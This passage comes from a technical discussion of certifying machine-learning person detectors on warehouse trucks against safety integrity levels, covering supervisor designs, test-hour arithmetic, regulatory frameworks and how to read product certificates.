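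The second design has 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 dangerous failures an hour, ten times the upper limit of SIL 1. This is an average over two possibilities. Most likely the supervisor has no faults and catches every miss, but there is a 1% chance that it has a fault and, at worst, lets through a miss every 100 hours. To reach the target, the supervisor must be more than 99.99% likely to be perfect, since the relay and brakes that both channels use already contribute 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, so this requirement is just beyond the optimistic end of their range.

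Testing can close the gap. Suppose the trucks run until the detector has missed 300 people in ordinary service, and the supervisor has caught every miss. A supervisor fault that lets through a large share of misses would almost certainly have shown up by then, and one that lets through a tiny share does little harm. If the fault lets through a share q of misses, the remaining risk per miss is about 0.01 × q × (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is at most about 0.000012 for any q. At 0.01 misses an hour, the risk is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well within the target.

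Collecting 300 misses takes about 30,000 hours of driving, compared with 3 million hours for a test with no assumptions about the supervisor. But this reduction depends on a 99% probability that the supervisor is perfect. If that probability were only 90%, the same test would give about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and fail to meet the target.

An assessor should therefore ask where the 99% comes from. The best evidence is a formal specification of the safety property, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests with no failures. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* adds another source, the operating record of similar earlier systems. The supervisor must also achieve SC 2 on its own, because the detector contributes no systematic capability.

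The 99% still holds after the detector is retrained, because it describes only the supervisor. This is an advantage over coverage, which needs a new estimate after every change to the controller, as Terrosi and colleagues warn. But the credit from the 300 misses no longer applies, because the new detector may miss exactly the people whom a faulty supervisor would let through. If the supervisor itself changes, its developers cannot claim the 99% until they have repeated the proof and the tests.

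The third design fails every part of an ordinary three-part claim except perhaps the hardware check. Even if the detectors failed independently, they would both miss 1 person in a million, which at 10 encounters an hour gives 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, ten times too many. An assessor should ask for about 30 million representative encounters without a joint miss, and for the same again whenever developers retrain either detector. This design suffers most from the conflict Terrosi and colleagues describe between safety practice, which tries to keep changes few and well documented, and machine learning, which encourages frequent retraining that leaves no usable record of what changed.

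### What certificates and regulators go by

Levy and Perl found in April 2026 that the EU AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI all require evidence of safety, but none gives a number for acceptable risk. They want an authority to set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. An assessor would then estimate the learned component's failure rate, compare it with that maximum, and repeat the test after an update.

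That would at least make it clear when a certificate had lapsed. But the method needs an enormous number of samples at the low failure rates a SIL requires. It averages scores over the inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than t above the average takes about 1.5/t² inputs. For the truck's limit of 1 joint miss in 10 million, t can be at most 10⁻⁷, so the assessor would need at least 150 trillion inputs.

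In 2025, Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE described how an independent assessor could examine the battery estimator discussed earlier. The assessor applies ISO 26262 to the conventional parts, including the software that prepares data for the network, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model. The assessor asks whether the model's training data represent actual use and whether the maker keeps checking this in service, because batteries age. They tried the method on one component, so the study doesn't show that a certification body would accept the result.

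Regulators have also moved towards judging a manufacturer's safety argument as a whole, as in the new UN rules for driverless vehicles. A manufacturer can gain approval under these rules without claiming a SIL for its perception software, so a warehouse owner can't treat that approval as evidence of SIL 2.

Buyers should read a product's certificate just as closely. Reeve shows a sample data sheet for a position sensor with SC 2. According to the sheet, the sensor's safety function is to provide an electrical signal that corresponds to the measured position, and nobody has assessed its digital communications for safety-related use. Similarly, a camera's certificate could cover distance measurement but not the network that decides whether the object is a person.
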